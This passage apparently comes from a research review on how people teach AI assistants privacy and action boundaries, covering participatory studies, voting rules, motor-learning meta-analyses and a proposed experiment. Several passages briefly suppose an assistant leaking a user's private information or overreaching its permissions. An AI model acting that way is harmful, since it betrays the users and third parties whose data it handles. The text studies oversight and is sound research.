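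With so few people, the study could have missed modest differences in experience. Each person also used only one method, and the robot eventually learned the game for all but one person in each group, so people had little reason to suspect that another method would have been faster. Likewise, if Ruth chose a channel once and stayed with it, she couldn't tell from her own satisfaction whether a different channel would have taught the assistant more.

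### Control over a personal assistant

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to Ruth's situation. They asked 450 people for real personal information, including things they did not want colleagues or relatives to know. An AI agent then spoke for each person in a simulated group chat. The agent had access to all of that information, all except what the person had marked as private, or none of it.

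Compared with giving the agent full access, respecting people's limits raised stated trust by 0.88 points and willingness to use the agent by 1.10 points. But giving the agent no information raised each by 0.97 points, so the benefit may have come from keeping secrets away from the agent rather than from letting people decide what was secret.

The researchers also varied how often the agent asked for approval. Some people had to approve every message, while others had to approve only those in which the software detected something potentially sensitive. The second group felt more in control, reported more trust and were better at spotting leaks, although they made fewer decisions. They were not significantly more willing to use the agent. A few well-timed questions might give Ruth a stronger sense of control than constant ones. But the software determined when people were asked, so this is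 not evidence for letting her choose.

### Does trust fall when the boundary fails?

Of these studies, only the 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues both varied how well a machine performed over time and asked people how much they trusted it. Over three rounds, the program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. People noticed the changes, but their reported trust at the end did not differ significantly between the three groups.

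This looks like unwarranted trust, but people may have been judging the whole session. Everyone saw 18 mistakes in total, so on that basis they had no reason to trust one version more than another. But anyone deciding whether to keep using the program should have paid more attention to the last round, in which the declining version made three times as many mistakes as the improving one.

The other experiments answer only parts of the question. Hsu and colleagues found that people felt about as much in control with a fake slider as with a working one, but the researchers did not ask about trust. Dietvorst and colleagues told people how far off their first predictions had been, and more than 80% of each group still used the model in some way in the next round. Everyone had the same model, though, so the experiment can't show whether fewer people would have kept using a worse one.

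In the group chat experiment, people trusted the agent less when it could use information they had marked as private. But Zhang and colleagues had told them beforehand what the agent could access. Ruth would have to discover that her boundary had failed. If the assistant tells a client about Ruth's hospital visit and the client never mentions it, Ruth has no reason to trust the assistant less, however she chose to teach it.

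## Who chooses when a boundary binds many people?

The client whose messages Ruth's assistant reads is affected by its boundary but has no say in it. The same problem arises whenever one boundary applies to a group, such as an office, an online community or everybody who uses a chatbot. People disagree about what is unacceptable, as they did in the content-filter study, so a shared boundary can't match everyone's judgements. Somebody has to decide whose judgements count, and the choice of channel can affect the answer.

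### Being consulted and deciding

Participatory design distinguishes asking people for their views from giving them power over the result. Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of citizen participation (1969) is a well-known version of this distinction, which *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI. On the lowest rungs, officials stage participation to legitimise decisions they have already made. In the middle, they inform and consult people but need not act on what they hear. At the top, citizens share control or hold it themselves.

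A group can have power over the content of a boundary without having any say in how its members teach it. Beltoft and colleagues point out that whoever designs the procedure makes value-laden choices before anybody takes part, including who participates and how to settle disagreements. Which teaching channels to offer is another such choice, since people who have only rating buttons can't raise a case of their own.

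### Two models of the same person

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) is a rare study in which people taught an algorithm through two channels and then chose between the results. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to organisations that can use it. Staff had been matching donations to recipients by hand, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives, so the network had to balance need against distance.

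The 23 participants were staff, volunteers, donors and people from recipient organisations. Each began by comparing 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, poverty rate and how recently they had received food. Software used these answers to train a model of how much weight the person gave each factor. In a later session, people wrote a scoring rule by assigning points to the factors. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their first model.

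Fifteen people stayed long enough to choose between their two models. They saw both as graphs, without being told which was which, and learned how well each had predicted their answers to 50 new comparisons. They also reviewed every case where the models disagreed with each other or with them. Ten picked the model trained on comparisons and five picked their own rules.

Many of the ten had built that model last, so it reflected their current thinking. Others felt it balanced the factors with more nuance. Four of the five who picked rules thought their rules covered what mattered and nothing else, whereas the software had learned preferences they disagreed with, such as favouring larger organisations. The fifth, who ran a shelter and food pantry, believed policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. He kept his rules even though they predicted 76% of his answers and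 the other model predicted 90%.

Lee and colleagues published both scores for 14 of the 15 participants. On average, the comparison models predicted 83% of people's answers and the rules predicted 78%. If everyone had picked whichever model predicted their answers better, the average would have been 86%, only three points higher than if the designers had used comparisons for everybody. The test also favoured comparisons, because its questions were also comparisons.

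But results varied widely between people. For two volunteers, rules raised the score from 56% to 80% and from 68% to 88%. Across the five volunteer models with published scores, comparisons averaged 77% and rules 82%. For everyone else, comparisons averaged 86% and rules 76%. A designer who chose comparisons for the whole network would therefore have represented the volunteers worst, while choosing rules would have represented them best. With so few people, this could be due to chance, but it shows how a seemingly technical decision can shift influence from one group to another.

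The channel also affected what people asked for. One staff member thought about daily operations and gave priority to travel time when she compared pairs, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules. She chose the comparison model as more practical, although the rules appealed to her as a way to push herself beyond her usual thinking. Ruth might similarly write a strict privacy rule and then label a dozen small disclosures as acceptable, and it isn't obvious which is her real boundary.

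Everyone who chose had already spent several hours using both channels and seeing the results. The study had no group without a choice, so it can't show whether choosing made the models better. The eight people who left early never got to choose, and models trained on their comparisons represented them in the final algorithm.

### From individual models to a vote

For each donation, every person's model ranked all the organisations that could receive it. The software combined the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives each organisation one point for every organisation ranked below it. It then showed the 12 highest-scoring organisations to a member of staff, who made the final decision.

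All but one participant thought some groups should count for more than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Members of each group shared its votes equally, so with three staff and six donors, each staff member had about eight times as much influence as each donor. Participants had a say in these weights, but the researchers chose the voting rule, and some participants found it hard to think of an alternative.

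Borda voting works better for ranking acceptable options than for setting a boundary. Suppose Ruth and two neighbours share an assistant, and a plumber asks it for a resident's phone number. It can refuse, ask the resident or share the number. Ruth ranks these options in that order, and both neighbours rank them in the opposite order. With 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, sharing gets 4 points, asking gets 3 and refusing gets 2, so the assistant shares the number. Ruth may have meant that it should never do so, but her objection counts only as a low ranking, which other people's preferences can outweigh. A group that wants hard constraints needs to decide separately who can impose them.

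### Adding up rules and labels

The food network could combine both channels fairly easily because the researchers had turned each person's input into the same kind of model. Without that step, the designer has to decide how much weight to give a rule relative to a label.

Suppose ten neighbours share the assistant and can teach it however they like. Three write rules that forbid giving out phone numbers. The other seven each label 20 past actions. Filters trained on each person's labels suggest that one of the seven would block giving out a number and six would allow it. The assistant blocks an action if more than half of the weighted input is against it, except where rules act as vetoes.

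| How the designer combines the input | Weight against sharing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each person counts equally | 4 of 10, or 40% | Share |
| Each channel counts equally | Average of 100% and 14%, or 57% | Block |
| Each rule or label counts equally | At most 23 of 143, or 16% | Share |
| Any rule is a veto | One rule is enough | Block |

The neighbours' views are the same in every row. If each channel counts equally, a person who writes a rule has 2.3 times as much influence as one who labels. Rules decide the outcome once they carry more than about 42% of the weight, although only 30% of the neighbours wrote one. The choice of weight therefore determines who wins, even though the designer may regard it as a technical setting.

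Setting a shared boundary is harder when people can choose how to teach it. People with more time or confidence may be more likely to write rules, so giving rules extra weight would give those people more influence. If rules were vetoes, anyone who wanted a ban would have a reason to write a rule. Counting each person equally avoids these problems but loses the difference between a firm prohibition and a mild dislike.

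Equal votes don't guarantee equal representation. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), an earlier paper on the same voting approach, warns that about 14 comparisons per person may be too few to learn an accurate model. In the food network, where many people answered as many as 100 comparisons, the models were roughly 90% accurate. Someone with little time to teach the model that votes for her may therefore be poorly represented, even though her vote counts as much as anyone else's.

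A group could set the weights itself. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method in which citizens vote on how much of a shared budget to allocate by individual votes and how much by priorities they have defined together. The neighbours could likewise vote on how much weight to give rules. Somebody would still have to decide how to count that vote, but everyone would know that the weights had been chosen.

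### What happened to trust

All the participants in the food study said the process seemed fairer and more trustworthy because the organisation was open and included several groups. Eight came to view the organisation more positively or sympathetically, some because they had learned how hard it was to allocate food.

One volunteer, however, trusted the organisation less after seeing the other groups' models, though she still considered the algorithm fair. She noticed that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her. Her loss of trust may have been warranted, since what she learned was true and the staff held nearly half the votes.

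The others' gain in trust is harder to assess. Lee and colleagues had no comparison group, and the people they interviewed about the system had spent months helping to build it. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers.

The algorithm worked well in a simulation using 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the least got about 20% of the food, compared with 5% when staff matched donations by hand, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. But this doesn't show that participation caused the improvement, because an algorithm the researchers designed alone might also have spread the food more evenly than busy staff.

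### Public principles for a chatbot

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried participation on a larger scale, asking 1,002 US adults for principles to train an Anthropic chatbot. Anthropic already trained its models on a written list of principles called a constitution. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", and could add their own after voting on 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

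To choose among the statements, the researchers used software that sorted people into two groups according to how they voted, then calculated:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. If 86% of each group agreed with it, it scored 0.74 and passed. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agreed, its overall support was the same, but it scored only 0.67 and failed.

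*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers this by protecting the smaller of the two groups, but not a minority scattered across both. If one person in 20 in each group objected to a principle and everyone else agreed, the principle would score 0.90. The majority did look after one such minority, though, by backing a principle about accessibility for disabled people that Anthropic's own constitution lacked.

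The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by only about half. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories tested, and did about equally well in language and maths. Both models learned from written principles, so the comparison tested the effect of who wrote them but not of who chose how to teach the models. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles.

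The researchers made many decisions themselves. They cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates and anything unclear, offensive or irrelevant, and they kept 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's constitution. They also removed a demand that the AI report illegal activity, because changing its principles could not give it the means to do so. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) classifies the project as informing a decision, because Anthropic had not set criteria in advance for accepting or rejecting the public's proposals. Anthropic did use one of the clauses in a model it released.

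### Testing rules against cases

People often agree on a principle and then disagree about what it means. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether concrete cases would help. In two university classes, 68 students wrote policies on using AI in their coursework. The researchers randomly assigned some students to a tool for writing and discussing policies, and the rest to a version that also let them add cases and vote on whether to allow each one. If the vote on a case contradicted a policy, the software suggested revising the policy.

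When students wrote policies with cases, 74% of the policies in one class and 73% in the other won majority support, compared with 23% and 37% when students wrote without cases. Part of the difference came from students without cases writing many more policies that failed. In the second class, the two groups wrote almost the same number of successful policies, eight with cases and seven without. Students from outside the classes saw no significant difference in quality between the two groups' policies.

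These policies governed students, not machines, but the method would suit a shared assistant. It checks rules and labels against each other, so nobody has to decide how many labels should count as much as one rule. If the neighbours agreed on "protect residents' privacy" but then disagreed about the plumber, they would know that the wording hid a disagreement.

In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2025) later applied a similar method to chatbots in six communities on the chat platform Discord. Over five days, 31 people wrote instructions for their community's bot, saw how it would respond to software-generated cases, and voted on whether to use it. One group hesitated to approve a joke "gaslighting" bot after seeing its replies dismiss people's feelings. But in the largest community, only six of the 429 members took part, so even a unanimous vote would have represented about 1% of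 the people the bot might answer.

### When companies ask the public

Recent projects have asked the public about limits on AI, but companies have kept the final decision. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four answers to each of several prompts the company had selected, and explained their choices. Researchers and language models then used these responses to propose changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The company adopted some changes and rejected others, including proposals to allow personalised political content and erotica, according to *Positive Alignment* (2026).

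OpenAI explained that people had judged single answers without considering wider risks, such as mass political manipulation. This is a fair reason for caution, but the company had chosen how to consult people and had not asked them to weigh those risks. It also did not check its final proposals with the participants, so they could not say whether it had understood them.

*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people from the United States and India read briefing materials, questioned experts and discussed AI agents in small groups. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, collaborated on the project. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it with safeguards such as approval before a final action. A forum can show which safeguards people want, but not how well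 they will use them. In Yan's experiment, people who chose to be asked then approved most of the overreach they were asked about.

### Can participation legitimise choices already made?

Critics worry that an organisation can decide what it wants, invite people to settle the details and then present the result as the people's choice. This partly describes the food network, 412 Food Rescue. It already wanted an algorithm, and the researchers asked people how the algorithm should weigh need against distance, not whether to have one. Participating increased most people's trust. If consultation can raise trust even when it changes nothing, an organisation has a reason to consult people and then ignore them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that AI companies have explored democratic governance but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it.

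Beltoft and colleagues reply that every founding process has this problem, because no democratic procedure exists to authorise the first one. They think designers should therefore be open about who holds power and on what basis. Consultation can be legitimate if its organisers don't present it as giving participants control. Participation can also change what the organisers believe. Staff at 412 Food Rescue had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but the volunteers' models showed that many did not.

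This reply is convincing only if outsiders can check what the organisers did with people's input. An organisation could commit in advance to criteria for accepting proposals and publish its reasons for rejecting any. Beltoft and colleagues also propose marking disputed principles as "contested" and printing the minority's version beside the majority's, which would let outsiders see if one group kept losing.

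They simulated their process and found that it stayed stable even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that well-intentioned people held three quarters of the seats on the deciding body. It therefore matters a great deal who fills those seats. A record of dissent also can't include people nobody invited. The families who ate the donated food took no part in the Pittsburgh study. The nonprofit had no contact details for them, and the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for them.

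## What can these studies not show, and what experiment could?

No study described so far compared the boundaries machines learned from people who chose a channel with those learned from people who were assigned the same channels, so these studies can't show whether choosing helps. Researchers who study how people learn physical skills have made this kind of comparison many times. The benefit of choice seemed solid, but it almost disappeared once they corrected for selective publication.

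### What comes along with a choice

In most of the studies, people who had a choice were also treated differently in some other way. For example, they could give more kinds of information in the minigolf study and had fewer prompts to answer in Yan's. These other differences could have produced the whole gap between the groups, or hidden an opposite effect of choice.

When the same people try several arrangements, the order matters too, because practice helps with whichever comes later. Researchers can't always vary the order to correct for this. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), 87 people taught a simulated agent to sort objects into bins, first without signals showing what it had learned and then with them. The researchers kept this order because people who saw the signals first would have worked out how the agent learned, and could have used that knowledge afterwards.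 This was a good reason, but practice may still explain part of the improvement. A study of choice would also have this problem, so it needs a separate group for each arrangement, because people who have explored a full menu of options can't forget it.

Comparing people who picked different channels is even less reliable. If users who write rules end up with better boundaries than users who press stop, the rule writers may be more careful people who would also have done better with a stop button.

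### The person's answers as the standard

Accuracy, precision and recall all depend on the person's own judgements, which can change, as they did when a language model interviewed people about their Bluesky feeds.

When unacceptable cases are rare, even a low rate of labeling errors can make a boundary's measured recall much too low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test actions are unacceptable to Ruth, but she is tired and mislabels 5% of the unacceptable actions and 5% of the acceptable ones. She marks 140 actions as unacceptable, but only 95 of them are. A boundary that matched her wishes perfectly would block only those 95 of the 140, so its measured recall would be 68%.

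Random labelling mistakes affect every group alike and mostly make real differences harder to see. A change in people's standards can distort the comparison more, because it may depend on how they taught the filter. If writing rules makes people stricter, a filter built from those rules could score badly against labels they gave beforehand and well against labels they gave afterwards.

### Short tasks and few people

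Most of the tasks were short and harmless, so they can't show whether people would still maintain their safety boundaries a month later, or how carefully they would teach if mistakes could cause harm.

Robot teaching studies often have very few participants. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) includes a study in which ten people aged 19 to 28 taught a robot a version of mini golf. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) includes a study of 12 people recruited from a university campus, 11 of them men and all with a technical background. The researchers caution that the results apply to people like these and not to the general population. A technical background matters particularly when people choose how to teach, because someone who roughly understands how a machine learns is more likely to pick a method that will teach it something.

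### What a clean record proves

The worst violations hardly appear in these studies. Suppose Ruth's assistant takes 100 actions without a violation. If its true violation rate were 3%, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.97^100, or about 5%, so 3% is roughly the highest rate that the record leaves plausible. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for this calculation. If a particular disaster has not happened in n operations, where n is more than 30, its risk could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. If Ruth's assistant takes 50 actions a day, a 3% rate would mean about ten violations a week.

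Comparing two arrangements takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% violation rate from a 1% rate, researchers would need about 2,300 actions in each group. Even that many would be enough only if the actions were independent, which they aren't if one person's boundary governs hundreds of them.

Researchers can plant violations, as Yan did, to make failures common enough to count. But people may read a prompt differently when more than a third of the actions are suspect than when one in a thousand is.

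### A warning from research on practice

*Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* (McKay, Yantha and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1997 experiment in which people practised throwing tennis balls at a target with their weaker hand. Twelve of them could ask for video feedback on their technique whenever they liked. The researchers "yoked" each of another 12 people to one of these choosers, so that they got feedback on the same schedule but had no say in it. The choosers threw more accurately in a later test. Their advantage could not have come from getting more feedback, because both groups got the same amount.

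Dozens of similar experiments followed, and reviewers concluded that choice generally helps people learn. McKay and colleagues combined 52 results from 2,061 people and found an average benefit of 0.44 standard deviations, which would put a typical chooser ahead of about 67% of people without a choice. But the average was 0.54 in published experiments and almost zero in unpublished ones, such as student theses. When the researchers corrected for selective publication, the estimated benefit fell to 0.11. Their model estimated that a non-significant result was 6% as likely to become available as a significant one.

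Small samples make this kind of selection very misleading. The typical experiment had 36 people, or about 18 in each group, so a difference must reach roughly 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true benefit is 0.11 standard deviations, an experiment can reach significance only by overestimating it about sixfold. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published average will be much larger than the true benefit.

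Four preregistered experiments also found an average benefit close to zero (0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.21). McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the larger collection by averaging 36 statistical models, most of which allowed for selective reporting. They estimated a benefit of 0.03, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.25. They also estimated that the experiments had, on average, a 6% chance of producing a significant result, yet 48% of the results were significant. A very small benefit remains possible.

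A newer analysis by Wang, Tao and colleagues (2025), *Self-Controlled Feedback and Behavioral Outcomes in Motor Skill Learning*, seems to contradict this. They combined 29 studies and found that choosers outperformed yoked learners by 0.70 standard deviations in later tests. But they found significant signs of publication bias and did not correct the estimate for it. They checked that no single study was responsible for the result, but that check does not account for missing studies.

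Larger experiments have been less encouraging. In *Exercising choice over feedback schedules during practice is not advantageous* (St. Germain, McKay and colleagues, 2022), 228 people learned a fast arm movement. Some chose which 24 of their 72 attempts they would get feedback on. They learned no better than their yoked partners, who got feedback on the same attempts without choosing them, and did not even feel more autonomous.

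*Increased Perceptions of Autonomy Through Choice Fail to Enhance Motor Skill Retention* (St Germain, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate cup-stacking experiment in which one yoked group was told that another participant had chosen for them. This was useful because, if being denied a choice is discouraging, that alone could make choosing look beneficial. Choosers did feel more autonomous this time, but the groups did not differ significantly in how well they learned.

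These findings don't carry over directly to Ruth, because the tennis players were choosing how to learn and she would be choosing how to teach. A different channel might let her tell the assistant something she couldn't otherwise express, a benefit with no close equivalent in throwing a ball. The findings do weaken the idea that people perform better simply because they are given a choice. They also show how research on teaching machines could go wrong if researchers run many small studies and publish only the encouraging ones.

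### Preference trials in medicine

Doctors also ask a related question about whether patients do better on the treatment they prefer. In a doubly randomised preference trial, researchers randomly select some patients to choose their treatment and randomly assign a treatment to the rest. *Doubly Randomized Preference Trial of Prolonged Exposure Versus Sertraline* (2018) used this design to compare a talking therapy with a drug in 200 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. Patients who chose their treatment improved more than those who had no say, according to UW News' *PTSD symptoms improve when patient chooses form of treatment, study shows*.

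*Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* (Walter, Turner and colleagues, 2017) sets out the arithmetic. To apply it to teaching a machine, suppose the two treatments are labels and written instructions, and that half of the people given a choice pick labels and half pick written instructions. The recall figures here are invented.

| | Labels | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose this channel | 0.70 | 0.80 |
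| Everyone assigned this channel at random | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Those assigned it who would have preferred the other (calculated) | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The bottom row has to be inferred. Because the first step was random, half of the people assigned to labels would also have chosen them. Their recall is presumably 0.70, so the other half must have a recall of 0.54 for the group to average 0.62.

The trial can then separate three effects. The treatment effect is the advantage of instructions over labels among people assigned at random, 0.14. The preference effect is the advantage of getting one's preferred channel. People who get it average 0.75 and people who don't average 0.63, a difference of 0.12. The selection effect is the difference between people who prefer labels and people who prefer instructions, whichever channel they use. Those who prefer labels average 0.71 and those who prefer instructions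 average 0.67, a difference of 0.04.

In this example, people benefit a great deal from getting the channel they prefer, but average recall is 0.75 when letting them choose and 0.76 when giving everyone instructions. A large preference effect alone therefore doesn't show that a designer should offer a choice.

The calculation also assumes that people who would choose labels do equally well whether they choose them or are assigned them. If choosing itself helps, the calculation would count that benefit as a benefit of the match. The result for the trauma patients has the same ambiguity.

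A study of channels would probably face two practical problems. First, some people have no preference, as was true of 69% of those offered a choice in one trial that Walter and colleagues discuss. Walter and colleagues recommend assigning these people at random and analysing them as a separate group. Second, most people could easily pick the same channel, since four in five of the rules in Yan's study were "ask". If nine in ten people did so, by Walter and colleagues' formula, researchers would need about ten times as many participants to estimate the preference effect as precisely as with an even split.

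### The missing experiment

An experiment on Ruth's question could combine the yoked group with the preference trial:

1. Researchers recruit adults who use email and online banking, most of them neither students nor programmers. Each person supervises a simulated assistant that can spend a real $20 bonus, so an unwanted purchase costs them money.
2. Everyone spends a few minutes trying a stop button, labels, rules and written instructions. They then say which channel they would prefer for payments, for messages and for private information, or that they have no preference.
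3. The researchers randomly assign people to four groups, with the same teaching time and the same model behind the assistant. The choice group picks a channel for each kind of action. The yoked group uses the channels that a partner in the choice group picked, but people supply their own labels and rules. For the algorithm group, software picks whichever channel it expects to be most informative. The matched group gets the channels they said they preferred, but hears only that the software assigned them.
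4. A week later, everyone judges several hundred new actions without seeing what the assistant would do. These include kinds of violation that nobody saw while teaching. Some actions appear twice, to measure how consistent people are.
5. People watch the assistant work, then decide what it may do without asking. For a random half of each group, the researchers have secretly weakened the boundary. They explain this afterwards.

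The main results would be recall and precision together. A separate score for the unfamiliar violations would give some indication of completeness. In the last step, if people's trust were warranted, they would delegate less to an assistant with a weakened boundary.

| Groups compared | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Choice and matched | An effect of choosing itself, since both groups use channels they prefer |
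| Matched and yoked | An effect of fit between the person and the channel |
| Choice and yoked | Both effects combined |
| Choice and algorithm | Whether people or this particular algorithm should pick |

The experiment needs the matched group as well as the yoked group. A good feedback schedule in the tennis experiment might suit almost anyone, but a channel that suits Ruth may not suit her partner. If choosers beat their yoked partners, it could be because they chose or because their channels suited them, and only the matched group can separate the two. Some yoked partners will also get their favourite channel by chance. If 80% of people prefer one of two channels and 20% prefer the other, 68% of the yoked group will get the one they wanted, and the effect of fit will look much smaller than it is.

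Yoking also creates a scheduling problem, because the choosers have to go first. St. Germain and colleagues filled their choice groups before their yoked groups, so the people who signed up later could have differed from the early ones. It would be safer to assign everyone at sign-up and give each chooser an earlier appointment than their partner. Some people may also drop out when they get a channel they dislike, a problem that *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial* notes in medicine. The researchers should follow up with these people and count them in their original group, or the yoked group will gradually be reduced to people who were happy with their channels.

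The matched group has its own weakness, because when the assistant is about to send an email, Ruth may not pick what she said she preferred after a few minutes of practice. The experiment tests a choice made once for each kind of action. Testing case-by-case choices would need a more complicated design.

Researchers with less money could start by simply comparing choosers with people given the ordinary alternative, which for an assistant might be an algorithm or written instructions for everybody. *Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface* argues that a yoked group is useful only if choosers do better than people given that alternative. If choosers did no better than either group, a designer would have little need to know why.

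### How many people it would need

The number of people in each group depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect and how much people vary:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance, or power, of detecting one that is. Suppose recall varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.10, such as 70% against 80%. They need about 63 people per group, or 252 in all. If they make three comparisons and apply a standard correction, they need about 84 per group. With only ten people per group, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.26 or more.

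Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 250 people per group, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. The effect of choosing itself may be smaller still. If it were the 0.11 standard deviations that McKay and colleagues estimated for physical skills, recall would rise by about two percentage points. Detecting that would take roughly 1,300 people per group, which agrees with McKay and colleagues' figure of 2,600 for a two-group experiment. With 63 people per group, researchers would find a significant difference only about 9% of the time.

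A study of that size would still be worth running. If it found no difference at all between the choice and matched groups, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.07 either way, which would rule out a large benefit from choosing.

The researchers could also measure each participant's recall more precisely by testing them on more unacceptable actions. With only ten, chance alone would give the measured recall of someone whose true recall is 70% a standard deviation of about 0.14, which would account for half of the variance assumed above. Using 40 would reduce the number of people needed per group from 63 to about 39.

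More participants would not prevent selective publication. McKay and colleagues recommend registered reports, in which, before anyone collects data, a journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish the results.
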